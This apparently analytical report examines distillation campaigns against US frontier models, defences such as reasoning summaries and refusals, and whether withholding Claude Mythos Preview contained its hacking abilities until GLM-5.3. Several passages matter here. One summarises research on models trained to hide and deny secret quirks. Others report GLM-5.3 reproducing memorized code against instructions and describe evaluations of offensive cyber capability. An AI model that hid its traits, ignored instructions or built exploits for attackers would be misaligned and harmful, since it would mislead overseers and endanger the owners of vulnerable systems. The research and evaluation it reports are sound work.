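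To test how much this kind of concealment helps, Anthropic trained models on its own models' transcripts, with either the visible reasoning or summaries in its place. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, the summaries clearly reduced how much student models improved at programming and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the protection as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around it.

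Outside researchers are more pessimistic. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models provide, and that defences look much stronger when tested against a student that does not adapt. Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about students that continue training afterwards. Both groups say defence is difficult because the details that make an answer useful to a customer also make it useful to a student. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, and a student model can learn from those same steps.

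Refusing dangerous requests involves less of a compromise. A model that won't explain how to make a weapon disappoints few legitimate customers, and a student cannot imitate an answer that the teacher never gave. But many dangerous skills are applications of ordinary ones. A teacher that refuses to attack a computer system will still write and debug programs, and a student that becomes a better programmer by imitating it has much of the skill needed to find faults in software. Refusals therefore probably work best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, and less well against cyberattacks.

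It is less clear whether the student also learns to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model distilled for programming may learn that skill and "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training. The difference probably comes from the training data. Posted conversations with ChatGPT include its refusals, while a dataset of only working code does not.

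### What the student does not get

All these students depended heavily on the models they started from. DeepSeek trained six starting models on the same 800,000 examples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 72.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-32B, scored 70.0 per cent, so size was not the only thing that mattered. Anyone who wants to distil a model must therefore build or download a good base model. Open-weight releases have made good base models far easier to obtain than they were in 2023, even for people who could never have trained one.

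Like a stolen weight file, the outputs omit most of what the teacher's developer knows. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the limits of human intelligence might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A developer who only distils will tend to stay behind the teacher and will need the next teacher to keep up. The student can continue with reinforcement learning of its own, as the best models in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues did, so this limit is not absolute. It also does little for containment if the student has already reached a dangerous level.

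Students can learn some things from a teacher that are not visible in its text. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied 14 models that other researchers had given secret quirks and trained to deny them. They trained students on these models' responses to everyday requests and on the probabilities of the most likely words. Under direct questioning, the teachers admitted their quirks 22 per cent of the time on average, while the students did so 65 per cent of the time at the point in training when they admitted them most often. One quirk was to become peppier as a conversation went on, and the students described it even though a single reply cannot show it.

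The effect was much weaker when the student did not share the teacher's base model, though that student was also much smaller, which may be part of the reason. If the base model is what matters, a rival who distils a closed model from outside will mostly transfer what is visible in the text. Prasanna and colleagues also found ways to train a student that preserved its gains in mathematics but greatly reduced the transfer of an irrelevant trait, a fondness for a particular animal. Distillation can evidently transfer ability without transferring character, so there is no reason to expect a student that learns a teacher's skills to learn its caution too.

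### Designing a model to resist distillation

Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, propose a model whose good performance depends on keeping its internal calculations within certain limits. Each step of the calculation would carry a "burden", a measure of how much it strains the model's stability. The burdens would add up over a chain of reasoning, and a higher total would leave the model fewer permissible next steps.

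Wei and Shu aim for a condition they call capability–stability coupling. If a student's ability is within ε of the teacher's, its internal stability must be within g(ε) of the teacher's, where g(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. A student that copied only the answers would then be less capable, less stable or much more costly to run. They call this a hypothesis and do not claim it makes copying impossible.

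So far the theory mostly describes what a solution would have to achieve. Wei and Shu withhold the definition of burden and the training method as trade secrets, and they report no experiments. The condition also covers only students from the same model family as the teacher, and an outsider can choose a student from another family. DeepSeek's students were built quite differently from R1 and could not have reproduced its internal steps, but they still learned from its text. R1 was not designed to resist this, so the example doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that a student can reach the same answers through different internal steps.

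Meeting the condition would also not guarantee containment. Stability in this sense means that a model's reasoning stays within bounds, and a model can reason stably about how to attack a power grid. A student that acquired both the dangerous skill and the stability would meet the condition, even though the capability had spread.

Wei and Shu suggest a reasonable test. A developer would train two teachers on the same tasks, one with the constraints and one without, distil matched students from both, and compare how much ability and stability each student kept. The test would also need to include students from unrelated families and measure how much the constraints reduced the teacher's performance.

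## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

American AI companies and officials allege that Chinese developers have been distilling American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. The companies' terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers collected such answers anyway. How much their own models improved as a result matters more for containment, but is much harder to establish.

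### The allegations

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

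Three American companies gave more details in February 2026. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, as Computer Weekly reported. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic gave the fullest account, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude.

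In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, brings the figures together in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought, according to Anthropic |
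|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers |

SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. For the February cases, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on technical records of the requests. Some records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

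The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He said the campaigns let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to build Kimi K3.

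The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

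OpenAI followed on 30 September by accusing Moonshot of a distillation attack. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the operation by 28 July. The users had obtained reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, but they had not broken into its databases. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it published no evidence for this and told reporters that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

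### The replies

China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory.

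*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports a more specific argument from the commerce ministry. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson is right that the practice is common. In a court case this year, Elon Musk testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and, when asked whether his company xAI had done this to OpenAI, answered "Partly." But Anthropic's complaint also concerns the fraudulent accounts, which the ministry's argument doesn't address.

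*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that American law supports a complaint about misuse of accounts better than a complaint about theft. A model's answers generally have no copyright, and an answer that any customer can obtain is hardly a trade secret. But using a false identity to regain access after a ban may break computer fraud law. Evidence that distillers had obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning would strengthen the trade-secret argument, but Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was none. What OpenAI reported two months later suggests that some distillers had at least found a way to access it.

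### How much did distillation contribute?

The scale of the campaigns mostly shows how much the companies wanted the data, though the agencies infer from this "sheer scale", and from the campaigns' sophistication, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, less than 1 per cent. MiniMax made more than 80 times as many without producing a correspondingly better model.

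This comparison has its own weaknesses. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and a small number of good examples can help a great deal, as they did for the student trained on 920 of R1's solutions. High counts can also overstate the amount of distillation, because a model working on a piece of software may need dozens of exchanges to complete one task, and some of the use wasn't distillation. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software.

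The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a more basic problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared at the end of September, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 in which the agencies say the distillation took place.

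The most likely explanation is that the agencies meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, released in January 2025. The listed models that are old enough to have been used for it, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not produce the long reasoning that made R1 notable. OpenAI's o1 did, but it isn't on the list. DeepSeek may still have used outputs from American models for the original R1, as Microsoft's observations in 2024 suggest, and the agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish. But their published evidence doesn't show that the original R1 depended on distillation.

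The list for Moonshot is also hard to interpret. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among the supposed sources of restricted capabilities.

Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation helped Chinese models catch up either. SCSP traces the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's general capability index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025 (values read approximately from a chart). Most of the narrowing came before or around the time that the agencies say the campaigns began, whereas one would expect most of it to come afterward if distillation were the main reason that Chinese models caught up. However, the gap might have grown even more without distillation, and SCSP rightly warns that such data cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those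 of distillation. Separating them would require training the same model with and without the American outputs.

Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was unlikely to be the "sole—or even primary" reason they follow American ones so quickly. Toner attributes at least as much to factors such as capable Chinese engineers and other ways of acquiring American secrets. Wildeford and Bearman, who advocate sanctions, concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's own training data.

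Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, gives technical reasons for doubting that the effect is large. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that a developer mainly uses a teacher's outputs early in the stage after pretraining, when the model learns to imitate good worked answers. A typical dataset has about a million prompts. Such data is most useful when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak, such as research-level physics. The developer must then filter more data and do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Lambert thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of final performance as this later work grows.

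Lambert also disputes that companies need the newest American model as a teacher. Research groups that publish their training data have often found that a smaller and less obvious model works better. Lambert argues that using an expensive model such as Fable 5 to grade a student model's answers throughout reinforcement learning would cost too much and help too little. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading, but Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to matter much.

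Lambert has a stake in this argument, since the Olmo models he has worked on were partly distilled from other models, as he acknowledges in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He is also reasoning from how developers usually train models, without inside knowledge of what Moonshot or DeepSeek did. Even so, his account fits the public record better than the agencies' does. DeepSeek published a working method for reinforcement learning, and other teams got good results with similar methods. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time and money, but nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

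### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Its general scores were close to those of the best American models. It scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Fable 5. Moonshot's own tests generally put it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the company admitted K3 still had "a noticeable gap in user experience".

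The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but they don't say when. Fable 5 became public only on 1 July. Moonshot employee Randy Xian wrote sarcastically in a post, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xian's reply shows that Fable 5 can't account for most of K3, unless Moonshot had access to the model before the public did. The reply doesn't rule out a small contribution, because a company can add new examples late in training, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its requests to a new Claude model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers, since Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February. The activity OpenAI described peaked more than a week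 after K3's release, so it is more relevant to Moonshot's later models.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run whatever code the attacker wants. In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

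| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (per cent) | 76.2 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model at such tasks. K3 clearly beat it but was still far behind the American models. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models did so in six or seven. The evaluators called these results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders. The evaluators had also turned off the American models' safeguards, so the tests measured abilities that ordinary customers could not fully use.

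The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation that would be good news for containment. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Fable 5 users whose requests looked dangerous often got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. A student model trained on such answers could match the teacher's general ability without acquiring its skill at cyberattacks.

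This is plausible, but it assumes that K3 learned much of what it knows from Claude. The gap therefore can't also be evidence of that, as The Decoder suggests it is. A model Moonshot built entirely by itself might show the same gap for other reasons.

The simplest of these is timing. AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. For a model released in mid-July, that lag implies the level closed models had reached between mid-December and mid-March. AISI had also warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would replicate the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, and GPT-5.5. K3 may have been released too soon after those jumps to match them, whichever models it learned from.

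Moonshot's earlier models were also weak in this area. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, long before Fable 5 was public, and found that it improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyberattack and mathematical reasoning. Filters can't explain the result in mathematics, since American models answer mathematical questions freely. Moonshot may have put more work into other skills, such as programming.

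K3's general scores may also overstate its ability. Some critics accused Moonshot of training it to do well on standard tests, and Epoch AI has found that open-weight models do relatively worse on tests with private questions. If so, the gap between K3's general and cyber abilities is smaller than it looks. Exploit development may also need more practice than a student model can get from training on a teacher model's answers. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that K3 was much more reliable on long attacks than earlier open-weight models but solved none of the tasks in the hardest set.

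A direct test would be to train matched student models on a teacher model's answers, with the filters on and off, and compare their skill at exploit development. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. Until someone runs the direct test, timing seems at least as good an explanation as the filters.

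Even if the filters helped, they left a good deal uncontained. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. Whatever held K3 back in July also did not hold back all Chinese developers for long. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by late September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

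### Countermeasures and their costs

Companies have mostly responded by trying to identify and remove distillers. Anthropic built software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests across many accounts, and shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the groups distillers had most often posed as. OpenAI banned accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and fixed the fault that had exposed its models' hidden reasoning. Wildeford and Bearman want companies to verify the identity of customers who use their models heavily, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

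Such measures inevitably affect legitimate customers too. Anthropic says distillation stands out for its volume, repetition and focus on a few skills, but an academic who tests a model on tens of thousands of similar questions may produce much the same pattern. Toner warned the Senate that many possible measures would probably flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal business.

The problem gets worse when distillers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's million customers are distilling, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else (the numbers are invented). It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than nine out of ten flagged customers will be innocent. The company can adjust the detector to flag fewer customers, but it will then miss more distillers.

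False alarms matter even more for another measure the US agencies recommend, altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. A customer who loses an account by mistake knows it and can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out and may rely on them. Anthropic says it is developing similar countermeasures that would not degrade its service for legitimate customers, but it has not yet shown that this is possible.

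Filters against dangerous requests have a similar drawback. According to ignacyr, Fable 5's filters kept developers from using it for serious computer security work, and some of them could switch to a slightly weaker model with fewer restrictions, such as K3. If enough do, the filters will push legitimate users towards the models that are easiest to misuse.

Just Security argues that private defences will not be enough, because a company that gets caught loses only some accounts and can keep whatever its model has learned. It proposes restricting exports to the companies responsible, then imposing financial sanctions if they continue. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures, and the same article acknowledges that China could restrict exports of critical minerals. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions against industrial-scale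 fraud but opposes a ban on distillation itself because it would be unenforceable. He expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Lambert worries more that Congress might pass broad rules against distillation, or against models that have benefited from it, which could in effect ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States. American academics and small companies rely on those models, and Lambert estimates that it would take at least six months to build replacements that people would adopt. Nvidia has also trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. The proposals from Sokhansanj and Fedasiuk avoid most of this harm because they target false identities and ban evasion, which honest researchers don't need.

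## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. The company does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but this time it also limited access to the model's outputs to a few dozen chosen organisations, so rivals had almost no outputs to train their own models on. In late August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison. The months in between are the closest thing yet to a test of whether withholding a model contains its capabilities.

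### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits for them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that it had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model reproduced a flaw and showed how to exploit it on the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases. Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while Axios reported that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands".

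Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that the exploits matter more than the discoveries. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered flaws, and experts needed a lot of time to turn a flaw into a working attack. The scarcity of that skill protected a great deal of faulty software, and a model with the skill removes that protection.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations could use it to search their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It assumed that attackers would get similar models later, and deliberately tried to use the delay, which Toner calls an adaptation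 buffer.

Sceptics suspected hype, as they had with GPT-2. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence for Anthropic's fears was more mixed on finding flaws than on building exploits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher. But the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked free program, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from it, and their leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

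Anthropic did not expect its lead to last. Logan Graham, who runs the team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, told Axios that other companies would release models of similar power in 6 to 18 months. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thought Chinese open-weight models would need a year or more to catch up.

### From April to August

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Many tests made it look equal to Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI considers misleading because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. Harder tests showed differences, but neither model led on all of them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 to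 65.6.

Within weeks, OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on some skills. Anthropic's announcement probably did little to cause this, because Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. The capabilities remained contained because OpenAI also kept its weights closed and filtered dangerous requests.

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Approved users got Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with filters against hacking requests. On 12 June the US government restricted both to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July and stayed available.

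Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and published its weights on 16 June. Foreign companies that had just lost access to the strongest American models could download a Chinese one for free. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking, but it scored only 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, well below Mythos Preview's score.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in a smaller version of Glasswing. Z.ai also admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

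From 7 April to 14 August is 129 days. GLM-5.3's weights became available to download two weeks later, after a total of 143 days, or about 4.7 months. That was about 40 days before 7 October, the earliest date in Graham's range, and more than seven months before Clark's.

Yet both forecasts were reasonable when Graham and Clark made them. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary closed frontier model would have reached its level around November 2026. Open-weight models had been trailing closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, so an open equivalent would have followed between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after the announcement. Z.ai took less than half that time, if GLM-5.3 did reach the same level.

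### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published the most direct comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The total is consistent with ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

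The success rates were 12.2 per cent and 13.7 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about ten successes, so a difference of six cannot show which model is better. Attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger still. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make a rival's free model look dangerous, but it also had a reason to make its own model look unmatched. Z.ai's figures also suggest that the two models are close. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 an average score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview in a separate test.

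In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used broader tests to compare GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at the 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3. AISI did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly overestimated how far they lag behind closed models. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

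CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and combined the results of several hacking tests by a method called item response theory. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, for two models A and B attempting the same task,

odds of A succeeding / odds of B succeeding = 10^((score of A − score of B)/400).

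If B has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance. In its second assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

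| Evaluator | Model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several tests combined | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits for known flaws | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Just under 5 months |
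| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of many tests | Closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
| Pogorelec, on Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 attacks in several stages | First seen with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Up to 8 months |

The results disagree mostly because the tests measure different skills. ExploitBench gives the model the location of the flaw, so the model only has to produce the exploit. The network attacks and Irregular's scenarios require a model to plan, recover from mistakes and continue through many steps, and open-weight models do relatively worse at that. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, but could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also treats its network result as weaker evidence because it is based on few simulations.

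Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the date from which the six or seven months are counted. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights leads to about February, before Mythos Preview, which would mean GLM-5.3 had not caught up. Counting back from 16 October, the date Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for the finding, leads to March or April, which would mean it more or less had.

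How good GLM-5.3 looks also depends on which Mythos model it is compared with, because leading models had improved by August. In Z.ai's own tests, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in a six-hour run of another exploit test, ExploitGym, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. The 50 successes in Anthropic's comparison work out to about five per pass through the 41 flaws, while leading American models averaged 20 in July. But Mythos Preview is the right comparison for containment, because the question is how long the level of capability that alarmed Anthropic in April stayed out of reach.

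Z.ai's best result is less impressive than it sounds. On CyberGym, where a model has to crash a program using a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. Epoch AI thinks the leading models had already come close to the highest possible score, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Z.ai has also overrated a model before. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote.

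Memorization is another complication. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized in training had helped the model. GLM-5.3 often reproduced memorized code even when told not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so this doesn't explain away GLM-5.3's results. But a model trained later may have been trained on more text about the flaws in a public test, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

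Together, the measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws but was probably still behind it at carrying out a whole attack.

### How Z.ai did it

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did not train a new base model but gave GLM-5.2 more reinforcement learning, in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. In one of them, the model had to find out why another model's training was slow, fix the problem, and prove that the fix did no damage. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. Another agent graded the attempts, and Z.ai counted that agent's verdicts only if the agent accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

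Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. It had not aimed for such a large improvement in building exploits, which arose because the model learned to do whatever earned rewards. By Z.ai's figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 two months later. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at building exploits as GLM-5.2.

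Exploits suit this kind of training, as mathematics did for DeepSeek-R1, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. A human expert acquires the skill through years of trial and error. GLM-5.3 seems to have acquired much of it the same way, but faster. Nobody at Z.ai needed to visit the people who built Mythos Preview, whereas Collins's laser builders had to visit each other.

The US agencies' September advisory offers a different explanation, naming Z.ai among six Chinese companies that distilled American models. Both accounts could be true. Answers from American models may well have made GLM-5.2 better at programming, and so a better starting point. But Mythos Preview itself was probably not one of those models, because only about 50 organisations had permission to use it. A group of outsiders gained access through one of Anthropic's suppliers, but no public evidence links them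 to Z.ai.

Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger role for distillation. But the model improved enormously at building exploits, the skill that American companies filter most heavily from their models' answers, which suggests that it learned mainly through practice. If so, Anthropic did quite well at blocking theft and distillation, but independent replication was faster than it expected.

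### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations publicly recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of test attacks in under three weeks.

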